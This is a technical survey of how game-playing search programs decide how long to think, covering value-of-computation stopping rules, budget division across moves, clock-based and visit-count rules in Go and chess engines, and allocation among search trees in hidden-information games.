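In an invented example, move A is known to win 56% of the time. Move B has won 10 of 20 simulations, and with a uniform prior its estimated chance of winning is 50%. One more win would raise that estimate to 12/23, or 52%, which is still below A. Even three wins in a row would not put B ahead. The value of one more simulation is therefore zero before subtracting the computing time it uses, and a program using the single-step estimate stops.

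Fifty more simulations could change the move, because B would overtake A if it won at least 30 of them. The probability of that is about 24%, given the information the program has. Averaged over all outcomes, the fifty simulations improve the expected result by about 0.013. If a simulation is worth running when it adds at least 0.0001, fifty need to add 0.005. The expected gain is larger than that, so the program should have continued.

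In *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012), Tolpin and Shimony remark that the single-step value of a sample, meaning the expected gain from running one more simulation and then choosing a move, is often zero. It must be zero even more often in programs that play the most-visited move, because one simulation can change that choice only when the top two moves have almost the same number of visits.

Hay and colleagues proved that the single-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because the best policy continues whenever the rule does. They also showed that stopping is safe when the rule would stop both in the current situation and in every situation that further simulations could lead to. It follows that, with one uncertain move and one known move that wins with probability λ, the best policy makes at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. In the example with A and B, that limit is 2,461.

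The "blinkered" policy addresses this by considering any number of further simulations, but it assumes they all go to the same move. It would take the fifty simulations of B into account. On artificial problems with 25 moves, it clearly beat the single-step policy, which soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

For Go, where the program has no reliable probability model, they used an upper bound on the value of further simulations. Let the best move have an average result of m on a scale from 0 to 1, and let another move i have an average of mᵢ after nᵢ simulations. The search stops when, for every such move,

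2 · (1 − m)/nᵢ · exp(−1.37 · (m − mᵢ)² · nᵢ) ≤ c

and a matching condition holds for the best move. With two moves at 1,000 simulations each and averages of 0.55 and 0.50, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the averages are 0.55 and 0.45, it is about 10⁻⁹. At c = 10⁻⁶ the program continues in the first state and stops in the second.

Hay and colleagues built this into the Go program Pachi and played it against Pachi's ordinary search on a 9×9 board. Both versions could carry unused simulations over to the next move. With 10,000 simulations per move, the new version won 64% of 1,000 games (95% interval 61% to 67%), an advantage of about 100 Elo. The advantage was greatest at intermediate budgets, because stopping early led to bad moves when the budget was small, and the saved simulations helped little on later moves when it was very large.

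Only part of the 100 Elo comes from stopping. The new version also used a different formula to divide simulations among the moves at the current state, and Hay and colleagues chose c = 10⁻⁶ after seeing how several values performed. The rule would need to change for a program with a policy prior. Such a program rarely simulates moves to which its network gives a low probability, and the bound stays high for any move with few simulations, so the search would almost never stop.

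### The full stopping rule

A program that decides whether to stop by looking only one step ahead can miss a gain that lies several steps away. It should compare stopping now with the best of all later stopping points. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) derives this comparison for neural networks that refine their answer in repeated steps and learn when to stop, and the derivation applies equally well to blocks of simulations.

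Let W(d) be the value of the move the program would play after d blocks, D the largest number allowed and c the cost of a block. After d blocks, the cost of those blocks is already spent and no longer matters. The best result still obtainable is

F(d) = max over k from d to D of [ W(k) − c·(k − d) ]

At the last block there is nothing left to choose, so F(D) = W(D). At any earlier point the program can stop and get W(d), or pay c for one more block and then do as well as possible from there. Therefore

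F(d) = max{ W(d), F(d+1) − c }

and stopping is right exactly when W(d) ≥ F(d+1) − c. The values are worked out backwards from D.

Salla and Stepputtis give a case with three steps, a cost of 1 per step and values of 0, 0 and 3:

| Step d | W(d) | F(d+1) − c | F(d) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | – | 3 | Stop |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Continue |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Continue |

The second step brings no gain, so a one-step rule stops after the first. The full rule continues to the third because its gain of 3 outweighs the two extra steps. Search in games can follow this pattern. In Haque and colleagues' chess endgame, the program switched to a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations.

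The one-step rule is correct if returns diminish, meaning that each block adds no more than the one before it, because once a block is not worth running, no later block is either. Returns averaged over many states may well diminish even when returns in the individual states do not, since many sudden jumps at different points average out to a smooth curve. Diminishing returns measured in matches therefore don't justify using the one-step rule in each state.

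In a real search, W(d) is unknown in advance, so the program has to replace F(d+1) with its expected value given the results so far. The number of possible results grows enormously with the number of simulations. Although the recursion defines the right answer, computing it during a game would take far too long.

### Dividing a budget between states

The cost c has so far been a given number. In a game with one clock, a simulation the program uses now is one it can't use later. Hay and colleagues therefore define the cost of a simulation in the current state as the value of adding one simulation to the budget of a future state.

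Suppose a program has N simulations for several states, and let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the expected loss from imperfect play in state i after nᵢ simulations. It wants the smallest total loss. If one more simulation would reduce the loss in state 1 by more than the loss of one would raise it in state 2, moving a simulation from state 2 to state 1 helps. No such transfer is left to make when

−L₁′(n₁) = −L₂′(n₂) = … = λ

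for every state that receives any simulations. The program should equalise the marginal gains, which are the gains from the last simulation in each state. The common value λ is the price of a simulation. If returns diminish in every state, the division that satisfies this rule is the best one. Otherwise it may only be better than its near neighbours.

Suppose the expected loss after n simulations is 1/√n in an easy state and 8/√n in a hard one, and 1,600 simulations are available in total. One more simulation reduces the loss by about 0.5/n^1.5 in the easy state and 4/n^1.5 in the hard one. If each state gets 800 simulations, the last one in the hard state reduces the loss eight times as much as the last one in the easy state. The two reductions are equal when the hard state gets 8^(2/3) = 4 times as many simulations as the easy one.

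| Easy state | Hard state | Loss in easy state | Loss in hard state | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | 0.035 | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| 320 | 1,280 | 0.056 | 0.224 | 0.280 |
| 1,280 | 320 | 0.028 | 0.447 | 0.475 |

The best split reduces the loss by 12%. An equal split would need about 2,074 simulations to do as well, so the adaptive budget saves 23% of them. But if the program confuses the two states, its loss rises by 0.157, about four times what it gains when it is right. A difficulty signal therefore has to be right about 80% of the time to break even with the equal split.

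That figure applies to a program that acts as if its signal were always right. If the signal is right 80% of the time, the program should divide the simulations less unevenly, with about 1,060 for the state marked hard and 540 for the other. The expected loss is then 0.306, lower than with an equal split. By the same calculation, any signal that is right more than half the time gives some improvement, as long as the program allows for its errors. But the improvement shrinks quickly as reliability falls, and at 80% it is only a third of what a perfect signal would bring.

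Salla and Stepputtis prove a more general result about the advantage of adapting the number of steps to the state. In their example, three of four equally common states reach the full value of 1 after a single step, while the fourth gains 1/4 with each step and reaches 1 after four. A program that takes one step on each easy state and four on the hard one gets the full value with an average of 1.75 steps. A program that ignores the state when choosing its number of steps, even if it chooses at random, gets an average value of at most 0.859 with the same average number of steps. The proof assumes that the adaptive program always identifies the hard states correctly.

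During a game, the program also has to divide its budget before later positions have arisen. It cannot equalise gains between the current position and later ones, so it needs an estimate of λ. Hay and colleagues used one fixed λ for the whole game, which is reasonable only if a simulation saved now will be worth about as much on a later move as it was in the games used to set λ.

### Learning more is not the same as playing better

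Many difficulty signals measure uncertainty, for instance by how widely the visits are spread over the moves. A program could use its simulations where it is most uncertain, or where a simulation would provide the most information. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) examines when these approaches lead to the same choices as the value of computation.

The paper models many kinds of search as one decision process. The environment, such as the true values of the moves, is unknown, and the loss depends on the final decision. Each computation uses resources, returns an observation, and may make new computations available, as expanding a leaf does in a tree. The state of the process is the full record of computations and results, and the program may stop at any point. This process covers a fixed budget, a penalty for each computation, and a search that must continue until it has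 proved its answer correct. For the version with a penalty, the best policy satisfies the expected-value form of the stopping recursion.

Tuisov distinguishes two values of a computation. The myopic value is what the computation is worth if the program stops right after it, as in the single-step assumption. The dynamic value is what it is worth if the program makes the best possible use of all later computation. Sezener and Dayan had drawn a similar distinction for tree search in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020). Expanding a leaf may have a myopic value of zero and still be worthwhile, because it lets the search reach positions that can change the move.

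Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about some quantity, such as which move is best. Tuisov proves that information gain equals the myopic value of computation if the final task is to state probabilities and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. A game program instead picks a move, and its loss is the difference in value between the best move and the one it plays. For that loss, the two measures can differ without limit.

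Tuisov's proof uses two unknown facts. The first is a fair coin toss, where a wrong guess brings a small loss ε. The second is an event with probability q below one half, where a wrong guess brings a loss of 1. With q = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, revealing the coin toss gives 1 bit of information and revealing the event gives 0.47 bits. After the paper's rescaling of losses to at most 1, revealing the coin toss is worth about 0.005 and revealing the event about 0.099. A program that maximises information would therefore reveal the coin toss, which is worth a twentieth as much as revealing the event, and a smaller ε can make this ratio arbitrarily small.

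The same thing happens with two equally good moves, where settling which is better brings information but no improvement in play.

Knowing that a computation will yield little information is more useful, because this limits the computation's value. If the loss never exceeds L and depends only on the quantity being learned, the myopic value of a computation is at most L·√(I/2), where I is the information gain in nats. With L = 1 and I = 0.0002, the value is at most 0.01. A program could use this bound as a reason to skip a step, although the bound covers only that step and not what it might lead to. Tuisov also notes that knowing which move is best doesn't generally determine the loss from a mistake, and when it doesn't, the quantity being learned must include more than which move is best.

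The framework also shows what ordinary MCTS leaves out. Tuisov derives UCT, the classic MCTS selection formula and a forerunner of PUCT, by simplifying the dynamic value at the current state in stages. The last stages treat each position in the tree as a separate choice and replace the expected improvement with a bonus for rarely visited moves. These simplifications discard, among other things, the size of the value gaps at the current state and the chance that a discovery deep in the tree affects the move, both of which a stopping rule needs. The paper is entirely theoretical and doesn't cover games that continue while the program thinks.

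### Deciding how long to think takes thought

One objection is that calculating the value of a simulation also takes computation. If the program should compute something only when it is worth the time, it seems that it should first work out whether calculating that value is worth the time, and so on without end.

Russell and Subramanian (1995) observe that perfectly rational agents cannot exist in nontrivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) point out that any resources a program uses to plan its reasoning are no longer available for solving the problem. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that three basic versions of the problem of choosing what to compute are computationally hard. Tuisov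 remarks that solving the equations for the best policy is generally as hard as the original search.

The usual response is to give up on finding the best policy and use a rule that takes little computation. The designer or a training run sets the rule before the game, and the program applies it without calculating whether to do so, so the regress stops after one level. Russell and Wefald did this in 1989 by using the single-step assumption to get an algorithm with little overhead, though they acknowledged that the assumption was "untenable in general". Hay and colleagues' test for Go takes a few arithmetic operations per move.

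A rule is worth using if it saves more time than it takes to run, without harming play. If a test takes as long as one simulation and the program runs it every 50 simulations, it adds 2% to the search time, so it has to avoid more than about 2% of the simulations to save time overall. A test that took as long as 25 simulations, run equally often, would have to avoid about a third of them. The objection therefore rules out a program that always searches for exactly the right time, but it gives no reason to prefer a fixed budget, which is also quick to apply but ignores the state. How well the quick rules work has to be tested by experiment.

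### Do human chess players follow the value of computation?

Human players face the same choice with far less computation available, and they cannot be solving the stopping recursion during a game. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether players' thinking times follow it anyway. They analysed 519 million moves from 12.49 million games played in 2019 on the chess site Lichess, under 11 different time limits. They used only the 15th to the 75th move of each game, counting both players' moves, to avoid memorised openings and unusually long endings.

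They measured the benefit of thinking with Stockfish. A search to depth 1 stood for a player's first impression, and a search to depth 15 for the result of careful thought. The benefit is the difference in winning probability, as judged at depth 15, between the moves the two searches choose, so it is zero if they choose the same move. This is close to the value-based definition of hardness, but it uses a different engine and a very shallow first search.

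Under all 11 time limits, players thought longer where the benefit was greater. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in games with one minute per player and 6.7 seconds in games with ten minutes, or about 1.1% of the player's starting time in both cases. The relationship was stronger among higher-rated players, though Russek and colleagues call the change modest. Within a player's game, the rank correlation between thinking time and benefit was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time has other causes.

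A player cannot know the benefit before thinking, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit. They gave each of the five most promising moves a bell-shaped distribution of possible values around its depth-1 estimate and averaged the gain over these distributions. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Even in positions where deeper search did not change the move, players took longer if the expected benefit was high. This agrees with the theory, which values a computation by its expected benefit. However, the widths of the distributions came from the depth-15 search, so the calculation uses information that the players did not have.

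Russek and colleagues then measured the cost of time from the games themselves. They grouped positions by the player's remaining time and advantage on the board and counted how often the player went on to win. The cost of thinking is the drop in this winning rate as the clock runs down. Doubling the time spent more than doubles the cost, and the cost is higher when less time remains. A player who weighed this cost correctly would spend more time on positions where thinking has a greater benefit, though each further increase in benefit would add less time. The player would also take longer in games with longer time limits. The players did both. The first pattern has other possible explanations, since people's response times often level off as choices become harder.

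Under the calculated policy, players would move steadily faster as their time ran down, all else being equal. The actual players were slowest in the middle of the game, and their remaining time affected them less than it should have. They also played at different speeds under different time limits, even when the time left, their advantage and the benefit from thinking were the same. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical thinking time for each kind of position under each time limit, and reuse it without recalculating what the time is worth.

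## Rules based on the clock and on visit counts

Chess programmers had rules of thumb for thinking time before Russell and Wefald worked out what a search step is worth. Baier and Winands trace the subject back to Robert Hyatt's *Using Time Wisely* (1984). Hyatt observed that grandmasters play standard openings quickly, think longest just after leaving them, and speed up towards the end of the game. He also suggested that an alpha-beta program search longer when the best move from the previous depth turns out to lose material. Donninger, another chess programmer, gave four rules for people and programs alike: waste no time on positions with one obvious move, use the opponent's thinking time, think for a long time before a crucial move, and try to upset the opponent's timing. He considered thinking before crucial moves by far the most important rule, and the hardest.

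Varying the search budget is hard because the program has to recognise a crucial move before making it. The rules in this section try to do that with information every MCTS program already has: the clock, the move number, and the visit counts and average values of the moves at the current state.

### Dividing the clock before the search

The simplest time limit in tournaments is sudden death. Each player has a fixed amount of time for the whole game and loses on exceeding it. The simplest way to divide that time gives each move a constant fraction of what is left:

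time for this move = remaining time / C

Huang, Coulom and Lin tested this formula in *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go* (2010). Their program Erica had 40 seconds per game on a 19×19 board and played 500 games against GNU Go at each setting.

| C | Win rate | Time used per game |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.4% | 36.5 s |
| 50 | 36.6% | 32.4 s |
| 80 | 43.2% | 27.2 s |
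| 120 | 37.2% | 21.9 s |
| 300 | 25.0% | 10.5 s |

With C = 20, Erica played far worse than with C = 80, even though it used nine seconds more per game. It spent two seconds on its first move and half its time on the first 14 moves. With C = 80, it saved more time for the fighting in the middle of the game, although it finished with about a third of its time unused.

To move still more time out of the opening, Huang and colleagues made the divisor depend on the move number:

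time for this move = remaining time / (C + max(M − ply, 0))

Ply is the total number of moves the two players have made so far. With C = 80 and M = 80, the first move gets 0.25 seconds instead of 0.5, and the share of the remaining clock given to each move rises until ply 80. Erica won 49.2% of its games with these settings. This was the highest win rate among the nine values of M tested, and each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the evidence for a gain over 43.2% is weaker than the paper's "strongly confirms" suggests.

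Baier and Winands started from a similar formula, in which the divisor is an estimate of how many moves the player still has to make:

time for this move = remaining time / expected remaining moves

They tried three ways to estimate how many moves the program had left to make, based on the move number, the length of the simulated games in the previous search, and the number of stones on the board. For instance, the estimate might be 50 moves with 40 stones on the board and 12 moves with 140. All three estimates were wrong by about 14 moves on average, and the choice among them made no significant difference. With the stone count and 30 seconds per game, their program, Orego, won 25.5% of 5,000 games of 13×13 Go against GNU Go. They used this version as the base for everything else.

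This base formula treats all remaining moves as equally important. Baier and Winands tested several multipliers that drop that assumption. A constant multiplier of 2.5 favours the opening, because every search takes a larger bite out of a shrinking clock, and it raised the win rate to 32.0%. To favour the middle game they used a bell curve,

multiplier = 1 + a · exp(−(move number − b)² / 2c²)

with a = 2, b = 40 and c = 20. The multiplier is 3 at move 40 and falls to 1.27 by move 80. The program won 30.6% with it.

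Another multiplier tries to measure how much is at stake. Orego's simulations play the game out to the end, so the program can count how often the player who ends up owning an intersection also wins. Its criticality is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose each side wins half the simulated games and owns a certain intersection in half of them. By chance alone, the owner of the intersection would win 50% of the time. If the owner actually wins 70% of the time, κ is 0.4. The program takes the highest κ on the board and multiplies the search time by 8.33κ − 0.67, within limits. A κ of 0.2 leaves the time almost unchanged, and a κ of 0.4 multiplies it by about 2.7.

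Baier and Winands tried this with κ from three sources. Orego won 31.7% of its games using the average κ for that move number in 1,000 earlier games, 31.1% using κ from its own previous search, and 27.3% using κ from the first tenth of a second of the current search. They suspect that a tenth of a second is too short for a reliable estimate. The version that used only the move number did at least as well as the two that used κ from the current game, so most of the gain probably came from moving time to a better part of the game, and little from recognising hard states.

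### Extending a search that looks unsettled

A program can also search for the planned time, then use the result to decide whether to continue. Three such rules recur in the literature. In the table, n₁ and n₂ are the visit counts of the most-visited move (the leader) and the second-most-visited move (the runner-up).

| Rule | The search continues if | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| UNST ("unstable evaluation") | the leader does not have the highest average value | f × planned time |
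| CLOSE | the relative difference between n₁ and n₂ is below a threshold d | f × planned time |
| BEHIND | the leader's estimated winning rate is below a threshold v | f × planned time |

UNST covers the case in the three-move example at the start, where B had the higher average but A still had more visits. When the most-visited move is not the highest-valued one, the search has often just found something that changed the averages, and the visit counts have not caught up. More search is then unusually likely to change the chosen move.

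CLOSE also looks for a decision that is still uncertain. If the program measures the difference in visits between the top two moves relative to the leader's count and d is 0.4, a leader with 500 visits triggers the rule whenever the runner-up has more than 300. Here again, the extra time doesn't help when the moves are equally good. Braun's chess training later gave more evidence that the concentration of visits can be misleading.

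BEHIND has less to do with difficulty. A losing player has little use for time saved for later, and a long search now may still find a way to recover.

Huang and colleagues added UNST to Erica with f = 0.5, and with M = 160 the win rate rose from 47.4% to 54.6%. Adding BEHIND, with v = 0.4 and f = 1, raised it to 60%. The constant fraction had won 43.2%, so the total gain was about 118 Elo, about 88 of it from UNST and BEHIND. However, the two rules also raised the time Erica used from 21.2 to 27.5 seconds per game. The paper's games with fixed budgets suggest that this much extra time would add around 50 Elo however Erica used it.

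Those fixed-budget games allow a fairer comparison. With 1,000 simulations for every move, Erica won 61% of its games and used 46.3 seconds per game. With the variable rules, it won 60% and used 27.5 seconds, so the fixed budget took about 68% more time for nearly the same win rate.

Searching during the opponent's turns, as Donninger advised, also helped. With UNST, M = 140 and no BEHIND rule, it raised Erica's win rate against GNU Go from 54.8% to 67.4%, though Huang and colleagues warn that this gain is inflated because GNU Go took longer over its moves than Erica did. They also tried shortening Erica's next search according to how much of the relevant work was already done. If the opponent took 10 seconds to move and 60% of Erica's simulations in that time followed the move the opponent then played, Erica would take six seconds off its own search. Erica won 52.4% of 500 games against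 a version without this adjustment, a margin that could be due to chance.

In Baier and Winands' Go games, UNST raised the base win rate from 25.5% to 33.6%, CLOSE raised it to 32.6%, and BEHIND to 29.9%. Checking the condition repeatedly and adding time in smaller steps brought UNST to 35.8% and CLOSE to 36.5%. They tuned the settings in shorter matches, then tested the best ones in 5,000 new games, so these figures aren't inflated by picking the luckiest setting.

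### Stopping when the leader cannot be caught

A program that plays the most-visited move can stop as soon as no other move can overtake it in the time that remains. Baier and Winands' STOP rule generalises this. After n simulations, the program stops if

n · (time left / time spent) · p < n₁ − n₂

The first two factors estimate how many simulations the program still has time for, and p is the assumed share of them that will go to the runner-up. With p = 1, stopping cannot change the move as long as the estimate of search speed is right. With a smaller p, the program may stop too soon.

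Suppose a program has run 800 of its 1,600 simulations, with 500 on move A, 250 on move B and 50 on the rest. B would overtake A if it got all 800 remaining simulations, so the safe rule continues the search. With p = 0.3, B's expected share of those is 240, which would bring it to 490, ten short of A's current count, so the program stops with half its budget unused.

If the moves kept receiving visits in the same proportions, the safe rule would stop after about 1,220 simulations and save 24% of the budget. This rule can never save more than half, because before the halfway point even an unvisited move could still catch up. The riskier rule makes a mistake when, for example, the search would have found a refutation of A at simulation 900 and sent nearly all later simulations to B.

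STOP depends on how far the leading move is ahead in visits, not on whether that move is good. It tracks difficulty because one move usually gains a large lead early in an easy state, while the lead stays small in a contested state and the search continues. It has the weakness described earlier when the network is confident and wrong, because a losing move with a very high prior soon looks impossible to overtake.

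Safe stopping alone won 25.3% of the Go games, no better than the base, because the time it saved accumulated late in the game. Baier and Winands therefore also multiplied every planned search time by a factor f above 1. With f = 2, safe stopping won 36.7%. The full rule, with f = 2.5 and p = 0.4, won 39.1%, about 109 Elo above the base.

They also ran Orego with a fixed time per move. At 425 milliseconds per move, or about 30 seconds per game, it won 27.6% of its games. To match the strength of STOP, it needed 650 milliseconds per move, or 49 seconds per game, which is 63% more time. The base formula, which divides the time on the clock by the expected number of moves, won 25.5%, no better than the fixed time per move.

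Orego with STOP won between 59% and 64% of its games against Orego with Huang and colleagues' rules at all three time limits on the 13×13 board, and 60% and 63% at two longer limits on 19×19. These win rates correspond to an advantage of roughly 65 to 100 Elo.

### Separating the phase of the game from the state

Under sudden death, any rule that lengthens or shortens searches also changes how much time is left for later moves. A rule could therefore raise the win rate just by shifting time to the part of the game where it helps most, even if the rule doesn't distinguish hard states from easy ones.

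Baier and Winands devised a control for this. They recorded the average time a rule used at each turn, then built a second program that always used that amount, regardless of its search results. If UNST averaged 600 milliseconds on turn 17, the copy used 600 milliseconds on turn 17 of every game. In Go, they matched the times to the number of stones instead of the turn. Any advantage the rule has over its copy comes from adapting to the individual state.

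| Rule in 13×13 Go | Win rate | Win rate of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| BEHIND | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| UNST | 33.6% | 32.6% |
| CLOSE | 32.6% | 31.0% |
| Safe stopping, no redistribution | 25.3% | 18.7% |
| Safe stopping, redistributed | 36.7% | 29.8% |
| Full STOP | 39.1% | 32.8% |

For BEHIND, UNST and CLOSE, the copy did about as well as the rule, so these rules succeeded in Go mostly or wholly because they moved time to earlier moves. This is clearest for BEHIND, which worked only with a threshold of 0.6. The estimated winning rate is near 0.5 for much of the game, so the rule classified almost every early position as behind. This explanation does not directly apply to Huang and colleagues' version, which had a threshold of 0.4, but that version's gain of 5.4 points was less than twice its standard error.

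STOP scored about six points higher than the control that copied its timing. Of its 109 Elo gain over the baseline, roughly 60 come from the timing and 50 from judging states. The control also shows why safe stopping without redistribution seemed useless. Shifting time into the endgame lowered the score by about seven points, and stopping in the right states raised it by the same amount.

Results in other games were mostly smaller. Baier and Winands ran tests against a base program in Connect-4, Othello, Breakthrough (a race to get a piece across a 6×6 board) and Catch the Lion (a tiny relative of shogi), with 20 or 30 seconds per player.

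| Game | UNST | CLOSE | Full STOP | Copy of STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 | 54.9% | 58.7% | 65.0% | 55.1% |
| Catch the Lion | 56.4% | 57.4% | 60.4% | 49.3% |
| Breakthrough | 54.2% | 53.1% | 58.2% | 47.2% |
| Othello | 53.1% | 50.0% | 54.8% | 50.4% |

STOP was the best rule in every game, with gains from about 33 Elo in Othello to 108 in Connect-4. In every game but Connect-4, its copy did no better than the base program, so the whole gain in those games came from judging states. UNST also beat its copy in all four of these games, unlike in Go. CLOSE did not help in Othello, perhaps because many Othello positions have two moves that are equally good or that a little more search can't tell apart.

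Whether it helps to shift search time from late moves to earlier ones depends on the game. In one test, a player that used one second for every move faced a player that cut its time to a tenth of a second per move from ten turns before the average end of a game. The player with less time still won 49% of the time in Connect-4 and Othello, but only 37% in Breakthrough and 31% in Catch the Lion, where players can fall into traps until the very end.

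The tuned settings are consistent with this. Safe stopping saved about a third of the planned time in Connect-4, so multiplying the planned times by about 1.5 would have offset the savings. The best factor was 5, so most of the increase must reflect a deliberate shift of time to the opening. In Breakthrough and Othello, the best factor for safe stopping was 1.25, close to what was needed to offset the savings.

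The best level of risk also varied by game. The best p was 0.9 in Connect-4 and Othello, so the program stayed close to safe stopping. In Catch the Lion it was 0.2, and the program skipped 68.5% of its planned search time while winning 60% of its games. Using a single p for all games would lose some of these gains. Baier and Winands proposed training a neural network on the quantities used by all these rules to decide, at short intervals, whether to continue the search.

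### Spending the remainder on the runner-up

Once the leader can no longer be caught, *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cazenave, 2021) gives all the remaining simulations to the runner-up instead of stopping. The condition is the same as for safe stopping, n₁ > n₂ + the remaining budget. At the end, the program plays whichever of the two moves has the higher average value.

In the example above, the safe condition first holds after about 1,220 simulations, when A has about 762 visits, B has 381, and 381 simulations remain. If B gets all of them, it also finishes with about 762 visits. The program can then choose between two averages based on equally many simulations, which is much more reliable than comparing a well-tested move with one tested much less.

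Cazenave tested this in a Go program that uses a neural network. For each result, the program played 400 games against a version without the change. Both versions had the same budget.

| Simulations per move | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 32 | 59.3% |
| 64 | 63.5% |
| 128 | 64.3% |
| 256 | 59.3% |
| 512 | 62.5% |
| 1,024 | 56.0% |

The lower score at 1,024 may be due to chance, since the standard error is about 2.5 points, or the benefit may shrink with larger budgets. In a different test, using a program that evaluated 32 positions at a time, removing the heuristic lowered the win rate from 68.0% to 57.5%.

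The budget here is fixed, so no simulations move from easy states to hard ones. But the result shows that safe stopping wastes nothing only if the program always plays the most-visited move. If it can choose by average value instead, the remaining simulations can still improve its choice, by up to about 100 Elo in Cazenave's matches. A program with a clock can therefore use them on the current move or save them for a later one. Cazenave did not compare these options, and the better choice probably depends on how much the extra simulations would improve the later move.

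### The clock in present-day chess engines

Leela Chess Zero, the open-source program from the endgame studies above, combines early stopping with a correction like Baier and Winands' factor f. According to the developers' notes in *PR1195*, the time manager aims to use all the available time by the end of the game and to give every move a search tree of the same total size, including the part kept from the previous search. It then lengthens the budget to allow for searches that stop early.

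Suppose 300 seconds and an estimated 30 moves remain, and the program searches 20,000 positions per second. It can then search 200,000 new positions per move. If half of each tree usually survives to the next move, the target size is 200,000 / (1 − 0.5) = 400,000. If the tree already holds 150,000 positions, the program needs 250,000 more, which take 12.5 seconds to search. If recent searches have used 70% of their budgets, the program sets the limit at 12.5 / 0.7, or about 18 seconds. It keeps updating the 70% and the other estimates during the game, whereas Baier and Winands tuned a constant beforehand. According to the notes, equal tree sizes may not be the best target, and equal numbers of visits to the best move might be better.

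Stockfish uses alpha-beta search and has no visit counts, but it too sets a time before the search and adjusts it on the way. In Stockfish's code from 2025, the planned time for a game with a single clock is, apart from a cap,

optimum = time left × g × (0.0121 + k · (ply + 2.95)^0.461)

where k is about 0.004 and g depends on the length of the game. In a three-minute game without added time, g is 1.21. The first move gets 2.3% of the clock, or about 4.1 seconds. At ply 60 with 100 seconds left, the share is 4.6%, or 4.6 seconds. A maximum of 6.7 times the optimum applies in both cases.

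After each completed depth, Stockfish multiplies the optimum by three factors and stops if it has used more time than the product:

| Factor | What it responds to | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Falling evaluation | The position looks worse than at the last move or a few depths ago | 0.58 to 1.68 |
| Stability | Whether the best move has stayed the same for more than eight depths | 0.67 to 1.93 |
| Instability | How often the best move has changed, with older changes counting for less | 0.99 upwards |

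The stability factor also depends on the previous move, so some of the time saved on a settled position can be used on the next one. At ply 60 in the example, the target falls from 4.6 seconds to 2.4 if the evaluation is steady and the best move was stable on both this turn and the last. It rises to about 29 seconds, twelve times as long, if the evaluation has dropped sharply, the best move is new after a settled previous turn, and the count of recent best-move changes is 0.5 per processor thread. The falling-evaluation factor refines a suggestion Hyatt made in 1984.

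The search stops at 65% of its target time if the move is obvious, meaning that the search has reached depth 10 and spent at least 97% of its effort on the best move. If there is only one legal move, the target is at most half a second, which is nicer for viewers according to a comment in the code.

Stockfish's developers keep adjusting these rules. They simplified the part about effort in November 2025, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (2025). In April 2026 they replaced the curve for move stability with a straight line. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260426-0735* (2026) lists 41,933 wins and 41,852 losses in 161,856 fast test games, and 27,819 wins and 27,692 losses in 108,726 slower ones. The optimum still depended on the logarithm of the remaining time in September 2026, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260904-1042* (2026) shows. Tests like these can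 detect very small differences between one version of the rules and the next, but they don't measure how much the whole system gains over a fixed time per move.

### Contested trees in games with hidden information

The closeness of the top two moves can also guide how a program divides simulations among several search trees. In July 2026, *Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS* tested this in Jaipur, Lost Cities and Splendor, three games with hidden cards or random draws. The program makes five or ten guesses at the unknown cards, builds a search tree for each guess, and divides 250,000 simulations per turn among the trees.

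The study measures how contested a tree is in several ways. One policy compares confidence intervals for the best move and its rivals, and always searches the tree where they overlap most. Two others score each tree, one by 1 − (v₁ − v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the average values of the top two moves, and the other by the visit ratio n₂/n₁. Both add a bonus for trees with few simulations. A fourth policy adds up the statistics for each move over all trees, picks the most promising or uncertain move, and simulates that move in every tree instead of ranking the trees.

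The program then combines the trees into one decision, either by adding their visits or by giving each tree one vote. The table shows the lowest and highest changes in score, in percentage points, compared with equal division.

| Policy | Adding visits | One vote per tree |
|---|---|---|
| Most contested tree first | −9.2 to +0.3 | −1.6 to +2.8 |
| Gap in average value | −14.6 to −2.5 | −1.8 to +2.5 |
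| Ratio of visits | −16.5 to −0.3 | −1.5 to +2.5 |
| Same move in every tree | −3.3 to +2.6 | −0.5 to +4.7 |

The large losses occur because the program adds up visits across trees, so a tree that gets more simulations has more influence on the result. Suppose two trees get 1,000 simulations each. The first splits them 900 to 100 in favor of A, and the second splits them 550 to 450 in favor of B, so A wins by 1,350 to 650. If 800 simulations are moved from the first tree, where the choice is clear, to the second, where it is close, and the proportions in each tree stay the same, B wins by 1,010 to 990.

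With one vote per tree, the harm disappears, but so does most of the effect. Each comparison has a 95% margin of error of nearly four points. The only gain larger than that is 4.7 points in Jaipur, and it comes from the policy that doesn't look for contested trees.

The study also let the program add a tree after close decisions and drop one after clear decisions. Of 21 settings, the best for Jaipur gained 3.3 points and the best for Splendor gained 5.1, but most settings made the program weaker in Lost Cities.

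Combinations of the two methods performed differently with a time limit of one second per move than with a fixed number of simulations. In Lost Cities, one combination gained 3.4 points with 250,000 simulations and 7.0 points with the time limit. In Splendor, two combinations each gained about 2 points with a fixed number of simulations but lost 7.8 and 6.1 points with the time limit.

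## Networks that predict whether search will change the move

In 2000, Kocsis, Uiterwijk and van den Herik trained a neural network to choose the depth of an alpha-beta search before the search began, long before Baier and Winands proposed one for deciding when to stop. Lan and colleagues point out that such a network needs retraining whenever the total thinking time changes, and that it can't revise its choice based on what the search finds.

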